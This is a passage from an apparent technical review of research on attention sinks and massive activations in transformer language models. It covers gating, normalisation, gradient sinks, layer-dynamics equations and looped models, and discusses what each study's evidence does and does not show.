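Perplexity was no worse than the baseline in any of the three models. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had much less success with DynamicTanh in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*. Their baseline had 2 billion parameters and reached a loss of 1.964 after 120 billion tokens. With DynamicTanh, training diverged at a learning rate of 0.001 but converged at 0.0005. The largest activation was then 73 instead of about 6,000, but the loss was 2.216, making perplexity about 29 per cent higher than the baseline's.

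The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. Qiu, Huang and colleagues trained their baseline at 0.0043, more than eight times the rate at which DynamicTanh converged. Sun and colleagues used 0.0003 for both designs, so they would not have seen a weakness that appears only at high rates. Their baseline gained almost nothing from higher rates, so the comparison is fair for that set-up, but it may not hold for models that train best at high rates.

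Qiu, Huang and colleagues also kept RMSNorm and capped the values in the residual stream during training. A cap of 100 made training diverge, and a cap of 1,000 raised the loss by 0.006. When the attention blocks had gates, training did not diverge even with a cap of 10, and the loss rose by only 0.003.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues explain these results by what they call outlier-driven rescaling. One very large entry makes all the others smaller after RMSNorm, and a high score for a token with a short value vector makes a head's output smaller after softmax. In both cases the outlier contributes little itself but controls the size of everything else. If a model needs this control, removing the outliers harms it unless something else, such as a gate, can control the scale instead. With gates on both the attention outputs and the DynamicTanh layers, the loss was only 0.018 above that of a comparable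 gated model with RMSNorm. They acknowledge that they don't know why training needs such rescaling.

### How sudden the spike is depends on the kind of block

In pretrained Llama and Qwen models, one or two early feed-forward blocks produce almost all of the spike. Sun and colleagues tested whether this depends on the blocks' gated design, which multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. They replaced it with the older feed-forward design, which applies a single non-linear function, GELU, between two matrices. The largest activation was almost the same, at 3,369, so activations this large don't require the multiplication in a gated block.

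They then removed the non-linear function as well, leaving a single linear map in place of each feed-forward block. In another model, they replaced all feed-forward blocks with additional attention blocks. Spikes still formed in both models but reached only 688 and 637. According to Sun and colleagues, these smaller spikes accumulated over several layers, whereas both non-linear designs concentrated the growth in a single step. They state this without showing how the values grew with depth in the retrained models.

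A linear block would be slower, probably because it can't single out one token as sharply in one step as a quadratic one can. Its output in a channel is proportional to the input's cosine with some fixed direction. If the first token has a cosine of 0.5 and the others have 0.05, a linear block that wrote 3,000 to the first token would write 300 to each of the others, while a quadratic block would write only 30. Attention has a similar limitation at the first token, where it acts as a fixed linear map.

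On the mechanistic version of the uniform account, components work in small steps. The sudden jump in Llama 2 contradicts this, but this ablation shows that transformers can form sinks without such a jump. The attention-only model had the highest sink ratio in the table, 73.9 per cent, and its spike built up gradually. The jump in Llama 2 is abrupt because of what non-linear feed-forward blocks can do.

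Both gradual models predicted text worse than the baseline, the linear one by a wide margin, so these results don't show that a gradual transformer would be as good. Gradual growth also concerns only the size of the steps. Most heads in these models still directed much of their attention to a sink, so a few tokens still had a special role.

### Gates in place of sinks

If heads use a sink because they need a way to write nothing, a model with a direct way to do so should have fewer sinks. A gate provides one. It multiplies a head's output Y by numbers between 0 and 1:

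Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(X W)

where X is the normalised hidden state of the attending token, W is a learned matrix and σ is the sigmoid function. When the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing, wherever its attention goes.

With one gate value per channel, the sink ratio in the 7B model fell to 4.5 per cent and the largest activation to 202. One value per head worked nearly as well (6.4 per cent and 186), but a single value shared by all heads left a sink ratio of 31.2 per cent. This makes sense if different heads have to be switched off at different tokens. Sun and colleagues also tried gates that couldn't respond to context. Gates with learned constant values and gates that depended only on the token's position left the sink ratio above 40 per cent, and gates that depended only on the token's embedding left it at 31.1 per cent. The ability to switch a head off according to the text so far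 is what replaced the sink.

The gate design comes from *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* by Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on the rescaling experiments. They compared gates in 15-billion-parameter models that use about 2.5 billion parameters per token and were trained on 400 billion tokens. Each activation figure below is the largest activation in a layer's output, averaged over layers.

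| Gate | Mean gate value | Largest activation | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Head outputs, per channel | 0.116 | 94 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| Head outputs, per head | 0.172 | 98 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Head outputs, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 286 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Value vectors, per channel | 0.221 | 125 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Head outputs, independent of the input | 0.335 | 471 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
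| Head outputs, never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The gate on the value vectors cut the largest activation by almost nine tenths but left a substantial attention sink. By Qiu, Wang and colleagues' own figures, the first token's share of attention fell by about a third, to 29.7 per cent, although they write that this gate doesn't reduce it.

The position of the gate may explain this. A value gate depends on the token that a head attends to, so it can scale the first token's value close to zero for every head that attends to it. In a standard model, a spike helps do this by giving the value matrix a constant vector to map close to zero, so the gate removes one reason for the spike. But a value gate can't turn a head off at one attending token and leave it on at the next. The head still needs a sink for that, unless it has a gate on its output.

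Heads in the gated models still contribute intermittently, even though the sink is gone. In the best model, the average gate value was 0.116 and most values were close to zero, so the gates blocked most of what they multiplied. The values also varied with the input. The switching now happens in a dedicated gate instead of through the attention given to one token. For the mechanistic version of the uniform account, gating therefore removes the extreme step but keeps the intermittent contributions.

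Gating also lowered perplexity, by more than extra parameters did. Adding 16 query heads, with 201 million parameters, lowered it to 5.953, while the per-head gate lowered it to 5.792 with only 1.6 million. Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the non-linear step that a gate inserts between the value and output matrices, which otherwise act as one linear map. Replacing the gate with RMSNorm on each head's output gave 5.847. The gate that never fell below 0.5 improved perplexity to 5.900 while the sink stayed almost as strong as before, so the gain from gating isn't evidence that sinks do harm.

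Much smaller models show a weaker version of the same separation. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, a gate reduced the largest hidden value from 74.9 to 36.2, but the fall in attention on the first token was within the variation between seeds. In another pair of models, replacing the plain running sum over depth with Block Attention Residuals reduced the largest value from 97.9 to 38.9, again without weakening the sink. All these values are below 100, so they are at most a small-scale version of the massive activations in large models.

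### Head size and text length

Sun and colleagues also found that sinks depend on head size. Cutting each head's dimension from 128 to 8 nearly eliminated them, but it also made the attention blocks much smaller and the model worse. In a fairer comparison that kept the total size fixed, a model with 512 heads of dimension 8 had a sink ratio of 11.0 per cent and a perplexity of 10.7, while one with 16 heads of dimension 256 had a sink ratio of 52.1 per cent and a perplexity of 10.1.

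They argue that a larger head has room to keep the sink's key apart from all other keys. The first token has to outscore the others by about 3.3 to receive 30 per cent of the attention in a 64-token text where the others score equally. A head of dimension 8 may struggle to maintain that gap and still match the remaining keys by content.

The effect of text length is harder to interpret. The training loss normally includes the model's predictions at every position. When Sun and colleagues excluded the first 1,024 or 2,048 positions from the loss, the sink ratio fell to between 1.2 and 13.0 per cent, while the largest activation rose to between 7,193 and 42,365. They conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction, because a head can ignore distant text by attending to the first token, and that sinks are of little use to models trained only on long-range prediction.

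But they measured the sink ratio on 64-token texts in all models, including those whose predictions at the first 1,024 positions had never counted toward the training loss. Heads in these models may well use a sink at position 3,000 and behave differently at position 50, so the measurements show only that sinks are rare in these models on short texts. The model with the lowest ratio, 1.2 per cent, also had a worse perplexity (10.6) than a model trained on positions 2,048 to 6,144, which had a ratio of 5.8 per cent and a perplexity of 10.0.

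These results can be reconciled with those of Barbero and colleagues, who found more sinks in models trained on longer texts, because the two experiments changed different things. Barbero and colleagues extended the upper end of the range and kept the early positions, while the large drop in the 7B models came from removing the early positions. When Sun and colleagues raised only the upper end, from 256 to 4,096, the sink ratio rose from 42.1 to 46.0 per cent. Perhaps 256 tokens are already enough for sinks to form in a model of that size.

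### Gradient sinks and the V-scale test

None of these experiments explains why training makes spikes so large when RMSNorm removes most of their size before the next block uses them. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) look for the reason in the backward pass, the part of training that computes how each number in the model affects the loss.

Let g(t) be the gradient of the loss with respect to a head's output for token t. The gradient that reaches the value vector of token s is then

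∂L/∂v(s) = Σ_{t≥s} a(t,s) · g(t)

The attention weights that carry values forward therefore also carry gradients back to the same tokens. Suppose each token in a 2,048-token text gives the first token 80 per cent of its attention. If every g(t) were the same vector g, the first token's value would receive a gradient of about 1,638 · g, and the other tokens' values would receive about 0.2 · g each on average. If the g(t) pointed in unrelated directions, they would mostly cancel, but the first token's value would still receive a gradient about 36 times as long as a single g(t).

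Chen and colleagues call this concentration a gradient sink. They measured it at the normalised input of the attention blocks, in models they trained with up to a billion parameters and in four released models with 7 to 9 billion. The first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times as long as the average for the next 31 tokens. The excess came mostly through the value vectors and partly through the keys. The first token's query contributed nothing, because this token can attend only to itself, whatever its query.

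RMSNorm passes little gradient back to a long hidden state, because small changes to the state hardly alter its normalised copy. Making the hidden state ten times longer cuts the gradient it receives from the block to a tenth. Chen and colleagues therefore interpret massive activations as regulators that limit how much of the gradient collecting at the sink reaches the residual stream. Their measurements fit this interpretation. At the first token, the attention block amplified the gradient enormously, but the total gradient in the stream usually changed little, because RMSNorm had compressed the block's contribution.

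Training minimises the loss, not the gradient, so it isn't enough to say that training lengthens the hidden state because a long one would weaken the gradient. The geometry of RMSNorm may explain the lengthening. RMSNorm discards the hidden state's length, so the gradient it passes back is practically at right angles to the hidden state, and moving a vector at right angles to itself makes it longer. Large gradients could therefore lengthen the first token's hidden state until RMSNorm has weakened them. Training changes hidden states only indirectly, through the weights, so this mechanism is plausible but not demonstrated.

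To test the account, Chen and colleagues reduced the gradient on the value path and checked whether massive activations weakened. Their modification, V-scale, multiplies each value vector by a factor that depends on its length:

v̂ = v · r / (r + C), with r = ‖v‖²

where C is a positive number that each head learns, initially about the typical squared length of a value vector. A sink's value vector is short. If r is a hundredth of C, V-scale cuts the gradient to between 1 and 3 per cent, depending on its direction. If r is a hundred times C, the gradient passes almost unchanged. Queries and keys stay as they are, so V-scale doesn't act on the attention weights directly.

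In a 300-million-parameter model, V-scale reduced the typical gradient ratio of the first token from 40.3 to 5.6. The sinks remained and were slightly stronger in several layers. The first token's hidden states had clearly smaller norms, as did the feed-forward outputs that produce the spike. A one-billion-parameter model behaved the same way.

V-scale also shortens the value vectors in the forward pass, which could reduce spikes for another reason. Heads need a harmless value at the sink, and V-scale supplies one without a spike. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a control in which the forward pass used the original values and only the gradients followed the V-scale formula. Massive activations shrank in this control too, and substantial sinks remained. This is the best evidence for the gradient account because the control does not change the formula for the model's predictions.

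However, the control doesn't isolate the gradient that reaches the hidden state. The gradient at a value vector also updates the value matrix, so weakening it changes how the head learns to treat the sink token. A stricter test would leave the value matrix's updates unchanged and weaken only the gradient that continues to the hidden state. Chen and colleagues tested the control at one model size, and they note that data, optimiser and numerical precision may also shape both phenomena.

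The gradient account reverses the usual order of cause and effect, but the two orders can both be right. The spike comes first within a forward pass and helps heads detect the sink, but over training, attention to the first token may come first and produce the gradients that enlarge the spike. The gradient account may also explain how gates work. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) points out that a gate on a head's output multiplies the gradient flowing back to the values, so it weakens the gradient sink even when the attention weights stay the same. A gate on the values also weakens it, which fits the sharp drop in massive activations in that model.

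The long-context models of Sun and colleagues look like a counterexample because their spikes grew roughly tenfold while their sinks seemed to vanish. If later tokens in those models do use the first token as a sink, thousands of them would send gradients to it, and larger spikes would be expected. Measuring the sink ratio on 4,096-token texts would show whether they do.

The choice of optimiser can also separate the two phenomena. In Guo and colleagues' small models, training with plain gradient descent removed the spikes but left the sinks. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) argues that the optimiser, rather than the architecture, makes outliers line up with individual channels. It also attributes their growth to weight decay, which is hard to reconcile with the 7B model in which turning off weight decay more than tripled the largest activation.

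### Released models with a gate or a learned sink

Alibaba has already built one such alternative, gated attention, into a released model, Qwen3-Next. Qiu, Huang and colleagues, whose team includes developers of the model, report that its sinks are weaker than those of the other models they examined and that the largest value in its residual stream is 38.5. In Qwen3-235B, an earlier Alibaba model, two channels of the first token exceed 1,000.

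They also describe OpenAI's GPT-OSS, in which learned sink terms are included in the softmax. They found neither sinks nor massive activations at its real tokens. This agrees with the results from the small models to which Sun, Chen and colleagues gave learned keys and values, but less well with that method's later failure in a billion-parameter model.

*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) examined a production model with a learned sink term and found that its twelve full-attention layers placed 34 per cent of their attention on that term, leaving 66 per cent for real tokens. The heads could still reduce their output this way, but they no longer needed a particular token to do so.

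Both Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS still have another kind of outlier, a channel that is unusually large at nearly every token. Qiu, Huang and colleagues call it a residual sink; it resembles the outlier features that Sun, Chen and colleagues distinguished from massive activations. In one of Qiu, Huang and colleagues' own models, the learned weight applied to this channel after RMSNorm was as low as 0.004, while most other weights were close to 1. The channel therefore contributes very little to the next block's input directly, and its main effect is to shrink the other channels. Adding a learned gate after each RMSNorm greatly reduced these outliers and slightly improved the loss. A residual sink affects all tokens in much the same way, so it departs less from a uniform description of tokens than a massive activation does, but one channel still functions differently from the rest.

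### Whether the pairing is incidental

Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks and spikes occur together because of incidental features of the standard design, and that either can be suppressed without measurably harming the model. The evidence that sinks can exist without large spikes is strong. Sandwich norm, DynamicTanh, value gates and V-scale all shrank the spikes but left sinks in place, in three teams' models of very different sizes. The evidence for spikes without sinks is much weaker because it comes only from the long-context models and the 64-token measurements.

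Ran-Milo's proof that a softmax head sometimes requires a sink doesn't contradict this conclusion. The proof concerns only sinks, and it doesn't apply to heads with a gate that can switch off their output. The pairing of sinks and spikes can be incidental even if the sink has a necessary function. The gated models support that reading, since sinks nearly disappeared once heads had another way to write nothing. Sun and colleagues also describe sinks as a learned substitute for a gate.

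Others argue that massive activations have a function of their own. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) tested the idea that they form because the residual stream has to hold both intermediate results and the final answer. Vemula trained models of 160 and 290 million parameters with two streams, one for intermediate results and a protected one for predictions. An outlier at the first token appeared in the protected stream too, and Vemula concludes that the model needs the outlier.

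The result counts against the explanation he set out to test, but it is only weak evidence about massive activations in large models. In the larger of the protected-stream models, the average size of the strongest channel was only 7.0 times the median channel's, compared with 28.3 times in the standard model. The standard model's outlier was no larger at the first token than elsewhere (a ratio of 1.01), so it wasn't a typical massive activation. RMSNorm still preceded the final prediction, so it is unclear whether the outlier served the model or the normalisation.

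Equal perplexity is also weak evidence that a change does no harm. Perplexity averages over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict from nearby words. Suppose a change raises the loss by 1 on one token in a hundred, such as those that depend on a detail much earlier in the text, and doesn't affect the rest. The average loss rises by 0.01, which raises a perplexity of 10.0 to 10.1. Sun and colleagues treat differences of this size as negligible.

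Other tests do reveal such differences. Qiu, Wang and colleagues compared a gated and an ungated model on RULER, a set of long-context tasks. At 32,000 tokens, the longest texts in their training, the two scored 79.8 and 79.5. After both models were extended to 128,000 tokens with a standard method, the gated one scored 58.8 at that length and the ungated one 31.7. The two designs also differed in how reliably they trained. At a learning rate of 0.008, an ungated 48-layer model diverged, while its gated counterpart reached a better perplexity than either had at a lower rate.

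Chen and colleagues' billion-parameter models had almost the same perplexity on Wikipedia text, 22.84 for the baseline and 22.83 with V-scale. When the models had to retrieve one of several similar facts from a text of 8,192 tokens, after the same kind of stretching, the baseline was right 48 per cent of the time and the V-scale model 62 per cent. On a harder version of the test with a single fact, V-scale was slightly worse at that length. Chen and colleagues also compressed the activations by storing them as 8-bit numbers on one fixed scale for all tokens, a method that takes little computation. The baseline's retrieval accuracy fell almost to zero, while the V-scale model kept much of its accuracy.

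## Equations and stage models of depth, and how they treat the outlier tokens

Some researchers describe the whole depth of a language model with one equation for all its layers or with a short series of stages. An equation that held for every layer and every token would be strong evidence for a uniform account. The closest to this is the equation of motion that Song and colleagues fitted to eight trained models, but they first removed attention sinks and massive activations from their data. Stage models give each stage a different function, and in some of them massive activations create the divisions between stages.

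### Two coordinates for a document

Song and colleagues ran 96 long documents (books, scientific papers and government reports) through each model, using the first 16,384 tokens of each. At every layer they summarised a document's hidden states in two numbers. Let μ be the average hidden state of the document's tokens, and δ the difference between μ and the average over all tokens of the other 95 documents. Let C be the covariance matrix of the document's hidden states, which describes how they spread around μ, and let tr stand for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The two numbers are

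u = ‖δ‖² / √(tr C²)

d_C = (tr C)² / tr C²

The first, document distinguishability (u), is large when the document's average lies far from that of other documents relative to the spread of its own tokens. The second, document dimension (d_C), measures how many directions the tokens vary along. If they vary equally along k directions and not at all along the rest, d_C is k. For example, if a document's tokens vary along 100 directions with a variance of 1 in each, tr C and tr C² are both 100, so d_C is 100. If ‖δ‖² is 10, u is 1. Rotating or rescaling all the hidden states changes neither number, so models of different widths can be plotted on one diagram.

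The eight models came from five families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Mistral, Falcon3 and Granite) and had 28 to 48 layers. In all of them, the typical document entered a small central region of the diagram after about a tenth of the depth and stayed there, ending near u = 1.08 and d_C = 117. For comparison, the researchers made 156 untrained versions with random weights in the layers. Most of those with small weights ended where u is high and d_C low, meaning that the tokens of a document had become nearly alike, while most of those with large weights ended at the opposite extreme, where documents are hard to tell apart. Only eight runs mostly ended in the central region.

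The trained models lay close together, at a typical distance from their common centre of 0.085 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.2. The factor was between 1.9 and 24 for groups of untrained networks with the same type of initialisation, but untrained networks are an easy comparison. The trained models also lay inside the central region, which is unsurprising because the researchers drew its boundary from these same models' deep-layer positions.

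A ninth model, Pythia 1.4B, finished training at u = 0.63 and d_C = 27, about eight times as far from the centre as the other trained models typically were. Pythia processed only 2,048 tokens of each document, so its result isn't directly comparable with theirs, but the tight cluster may partly reflect the choice of models and the length of the texts.

### An equation without a layer number

Let x_t be a document's position on the diagram after layer t, with both coordinates on a logarithmic scale, and let v_t = x_t − x_(t−1) be the step that layer t produces. The equation is

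v_(t+1) = α · v_t + F(x_t) + η_t

The effective force F is the part of the step that depends only on the current position. The inertia coefficient α measures how far a document keeps moving in the direction of its previous step. The fluctuation η_t is the rest of the step. To estimate F, Song and colleagues divided the diagram into small cells, subtracted the inertia term from each step and took the median of what was left in each cell. They fitted the trained and untrained groups separately.

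| Near the end point of the trained models | 8 trained models | 156 untrained runs |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia coefficient α | −0.001 | 0.287 |
| Direction of the force | Inward along both axes | Inward along one, outward along the other |
| Gap between two documents, per layer | Shrinks by 1.1% | Grows by 2.2% |
| Force relative to fluctuation (median) | 0.49 | 1.99 |

(The axes here are the two natural directions of the fitted force, which need not be those of the diagram.)

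With α close to zero, a document's previous step doesn't help predict the next one once its position is known. The inward force draws documents together weakly, at 1.1 per cent per layer, which would close about a quarter of the gap between two documents in 28 layers. When the researchers estimated the force for each trained model separately, all eight showed a contraction, with a median of 2.7 per cent per layer, which would close about half the gap.

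The untrained networks have the same additive design, so the inward force must come from training. In Pythia 1.4B the change came early, between steps 256 and 512 of 143,000. The share of deep-layer states in the central region rose from almost none to the vast majority, and α fell from roughly 0.5 to about zero.

### Differences between layers that the fit can hide

Song and colleagues explicitly assume that layers acting on the same state have similar effects. They need this assumption to pool steps from different depths, so a good fit is weaker evidence of uniformity than it appears.

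A document's position can serve as a proxy for the layer number. In trained models, u rises quickly in the early layers. Suppose that layer 3 always raises u from 0.4 to 0.6, and that no other layer receives documents with u near 0.4. The fit would then show a force towards higher u at that position, but not that a single layer produced it. The researchers acknowledge that differences between layers mostly show up as differences in position.

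Later layers all act within the same small region, so they can't be told apart by position. In the equation, their remaining differences become part of the fluctuation. If each late layer pushed documents in its own fixed direction, unrelated to its neighbours' directions, the fluctuation could be large while the average force and the inertia were both close to zero. Layers with random, interchangeable effects would produce the same result. In the trained models the fluctuation was about twice the force, which fits either case.

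Sorting the fluctuations by layer would separate the two. If the fluctuations at layer 20 of a model point the same way for most documents, that layer has an effect of its own. Song and colleagues don't report the fluctuations by layer. One could also add the layer number to the equation and check whether the equation then predicts the steps of new documents better.

The equation also doesn't cover the ends of the network. The researchers left out the embeddings and the final layer because both are closely tied to the vocabulary. The equation takes the previous step as an input, so the first step it predicts is layer 3's. This leaves out layer 1, the only crucial layer when Belrose and colleagues deleted layers of Pythia 6.9B, and layer 2, where the spike forms in several Llama models.

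### The tokens left out

For every document and layer, Song and colleagues drop the first 16 tokens and the last one. They then drop any token whose hidden-state norm is more than eight times the median of the rest. They say this step removes the attention sink at the start and the massive activations elsewhere.

The invented document above shows why they need it. Suppose the document has 10,000 tokens, each about 10 units long, except for a first token 3,000 units long, similar to a spike token in Llama 2 7B. The first token adds a variance of 3,000²/10,000 = 900 along a single direction. This raises tr C to 1,000 and tr C² to about 810,100, so d_C falls from 100 to 1.2. If the other documents start with the same token, δ stays the same and u falls from 1 to 0.011. This one token therefore moves the document far outside the central region. A token just under the limit of eight times the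 median would add a variance of only 0.64.

Excluding the first token also removes the most abrupt changes from the data. In Qwen2.5 7B, one of the eight models, Sun and colleagues found that the spike appears in layers 4 and 5 and disappears in the last two layers. With the first token included, each document would probably jump across the diagram when the spike appeared, stay far from the centre for about twenty layers and then jump back. A force that depends only on position would not easily explain the jump back, because the document would have been in nearly the same place for many layers without jumping.

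The researchers repeated their fit with different cell sizes, ranges and reference points, with half the documents, and without each architecture in turn. The near-zero inertia and the inward force appeared in every refit. None of these tests changed the rule for excluding tokens, so the law is a finding about ordinary tokens at intermediate depths. A simple check would be to raise the limit from eight times the median to 16 or 100 times and keep the first 16 tokens.

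The result helps answer whether ordinary tokens also grow more alike in the middle layers, which compression valleys alone don't show. Document dimension is related to the entropy that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured, but Song and colleagues excluded the extremely long hidden states when they calculated it. It rose slightly in the early layers and then declined gradually, with no collapse. They also show that the average cosine similarity between two tokens of a document, measured relative to the average of the other documents, is approximately u/(√d_C + u), which is only 0.09 at the trained models' end point.

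Ordinary tokens in these models therefore remain clearly distinct from one another in the middle layers. The two studies used different models and slightly different measures, but the result supports the view that the valley comes mainly from the spike token.

### Lenses, averages and three phases

Other uniform methods keep the outlier tokens but give them very little weight. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues applies one learned map, A·h + b, to every token at a given layer, and training fits this map to the model's final predictions on average. In a text of 2,048 tokens, the first token typically contributes about one part in 2,000 to that average, so the lens could fail completely on that token and still appear to work well.

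The outlier channels of Pythia 12B nevertheless affect the maps. A map trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with a modest loss of accuracy, as expected if representations drift gradually. But maps trained on layers with the two outlier channels did worse on layers without them than maps trained on layers without them did on layers with them. This asymmetry is further evidence that the appearance of the outliers interrupts an otherwise gradual drift.

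*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* uses the same kind of map to divide depth into phases. It compares the hidden-state directions that the matrix A alters most strongly at each layer with those at the next. In eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models, the similarity rose with depth, levelled off and then fell. The bends in this curve mark the boundaries between three phases.

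| Phase | Average share of depth | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Seeding Multiplexing | 20% | Hidden states spread over more directions; the model's final choice becomes the lens's top candidate at 35% of positions, up from 20% |
| Hoisting Overriding | 59% | The directions read by the lens stay nearly the same; the final choice is the top candidate at about 56% of positions |
| Focal Convergence | 21% | Updates become up to ten times longer and use fewer directions; the uncorrected logit lens begins to work |

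The procedure places one boundary in each half of the network, so it would return three phases for any curve of this shape. The lens's accuracy also improves smoothly across both boundaries, so by that measure the phases are sections of a gradual process. As models get deeper, the middle phase expands while the other two stay at nearly the same number of layers. Extra depth therefore seems to add middle-phase layers, which is the closest this stage model comes to a uniform account.

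The paper doesn't discuss attention sinks or massive activations, and it doesn't specify whether its averages include the first token. Including it could affect the last phase, where Qwen2.5 models cancel their spikes. For example, if ordinary updates have a length of 10 and one token in 2,000 gets an update of length 10,000, the average rises to about 15. Cancelling spikes could therefore account for some of the growth in update length, though probably not for a tenfold increase.

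The analysis also uses only the matrix A and leaves out the constant b. If sink heads add nearly the same vector to every ordinary token, the lens can correct for that vector through b, so the vector would hardly affect the phases. The evidence is correlational, as the paper acknowledges, and doesn't show that the layers in a phase share a mechanism.

### Stages inside a loop

Looped models offer a different test of uniformity. They run the same group of layers several times before predicting a token, so every pass uses the same weights. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) examined what the individual layers do in four such models.

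They measured how widely each layer spreads its attention. If H(i) is the entropy of token i's attention weights, a head's mixing score is the average of H(i)/log i over all tokens but the first. The score is 1 if every token attends evenly to itself and all earlier tokens, and 0 if each token puts all its attention on one token. On 256 school mathematics problems, they compared the scores within one pass with those of an ordinary model from bottom to top.

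| Model | Layers before, inside and after the loop | Correlation with an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 0.89 |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 0.81 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 0.47 |
| Huginn-0125 | 2, 4, 2 | −0.24 |

In the first three models, the looped layers have different roles, much as an ordinary model's layers do, and they repeat those roles in every pass. The evidence from Retrofitted Llama is weaker than its high correlation suggests. Its developers built it from Llama 3.2 1B, the model Blayney and colleagues compared it with, so it may have kept the original pattern. Parcae is a better test because the comparison model had the same design but was trained separately with a single pass through its layers.

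In every model but Ouro, the hidden states almost stop changing from one pass to the next. Yet they still change from layer to layer. Consider a loop of two layers, B1 and B2, that has settled, so that a full pass returns the state X unchanged:

B2(B1(X)) = X

Let Y = B1(X). Then B2(Y) = X, and applying B1 to both sides gives B1(B2(Y)) = Y. The state alternates between X and Y for as long as the loop runs. If X and Y differ, the two layers make opposite changes to the state, even though a full pass no longer improves the result.

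The same example shows the problem with an equation that has no layer number. The rule "from X go to Y, and from Y go to X" depends only on position and describes the loop perfectly, but it leaves out the fact that two different layers are involved.

Predictions don't always improve steadily within a pass either. In Ouro's later passes, the logit lens became less accurate in the early layers and recovered in the later ones. Blayney and colleagues interpret this as the early layers converting the hidden state back from the form used for prediction. Ouro has no separate layers after the loop to convert the state into that form, so the loop has to do it in every pass. The logit lens can be inaccurate on intermediate states, so a tuned lens might show a smaller drop in accuracy.

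### The case of Huginn

Huginn best fits gradual refinement. Its mixing scores don't resemble those of any ordinary model in the study. In a separate test, simple classifiers trained on its hidden states answered science questions much more accurately with each of the first ten or so passes, and then the improvement levelled off.

Blayney and colleagues attribute the missing stages to Huginn's normalisation. Huginn normalises the residual stream itself after every attention and feed-forward block, which prevents one token's hidden state from becoming far longer than the others. A single channel could still dominate a token's hidden state, but later blocks could erase that outlier much more easily than in a standard model. An update of length 10, which barely turns a spike token's hidden state in a standard model, turns a hidden state of length 64 by about 9 degrees.

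This comparison can't isolate the cause, because Huginn was also trained differently from Llama 3.2 1B and has only four layers in its loop. The correlation of −0.24 comes from profiles of just eight layers.

The researchers removed the massive activations from Retrofitted Llama by setting the output of its second feed-forward block to zero. Its mixing scores then no longer followed the ordinary pattern. The second layer runs only once, before the loop, so its feed-forward block apparently influences attention in all later passes.

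They take the result to suggest that stages in looped models require massive activations. But the edit removed the block's entire output, for ordinary tokens as well as the spike token, and this may account for some of the change. Deleting the block's output at the start marker alone, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did in Llama 3 8B, would be more informative. But only a model trained without spikes could show whether stages can develop without them.

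Ouro normalises its residual stream only at the end of each pass. The entropy of its hidden states doesn't follow the usual pattern, and Blayney and colleagues believe this may be because the normalisation periodically removes the massive activations. Ouro's attention still moderately resembles Llama's, so stages of attention can evidently develop in a model that normalises its residual stream after every pass.

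### Whether the excluded tokens matter to the rest

Outlier tokens can be argued to refute a uniform account or to fit within one, and neither Song and colleagues nor Blayney and colleagues argue outright for either position. Balef and colleagues come closest to a general position with their view that refinement and specialised circuits don't compete.

One can make a uniform account broad enough to include sinks. Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoFlow*, propose a theoretical framework that has the same rules for every layer and follows sets of tokens instead of hidden states. Let I(t,l) be the set of input positions whose content is still accessible from token t after layer l. It starts as {t}. In the most basic rule, each head retrieves information from the token with the highest score, so that

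I(t,l+1) ⊂ I(t,l) ∪ I(s_1,l) ∪ … ∪ I(s_H,l)

where s_i is the highest-scoring token for head i and H is the number of heads. The framework has no causal mask, but adding one gives the first token the set {1} at every layer. A head that always selects the first token then adds at most position 1, however often the model repeats the step. Such a head follows the same rule as all the others and happens to retrieve nothing new.

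This makes sinks unremarkable, but only by weakening what "uniform" means. The framework also allows heads to combine all positions or a fixed set of them, so heads that follow its rules can behave very differently. Because it doesn't represent hidden states, it describes a feed-forward block that writes a massive activation the same way as one that makes a small adjustment.

The two Qwen3.5 models give a defender of the equation a better argument. They use gated attention and, by Park and colleagues' count, have almost no sink heads, yet their documents end up in the same part of the diagram as those of models with strong sinks, such as Mistral 7B. In Pythia, ordinary tokens reached the central region between training steps 256 and 512, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw sinks and massive activations emerge in Pythia models after roughly 1,000 steps. If both timings hold for the same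 model, ordinary tokens can behave as the equation describes before the outliers exist.

However, Song and colleagues excluded the outlier tokens only from their averages, so ordinary tokens in the six older models could still attend to any sinks during measurement. The sinks may help keep those tokens in the central region, and the gates in Qwen3.5 may do the same. Untrained networks with small weights drift outward and their tokens become nearly alike, which shows what can happen when nothing limits mixing.

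One could test this directly by deleting the spike in a model such as Qwen2.5 7B and recalculating u and d_C for the ordinary tokens. If the documents stayed in the central region, treating the outliers as a separate mechanism would be reasonable. If the documents drifted towards high u and low d_C, the equation would depend on the tokens excluded from the fit.
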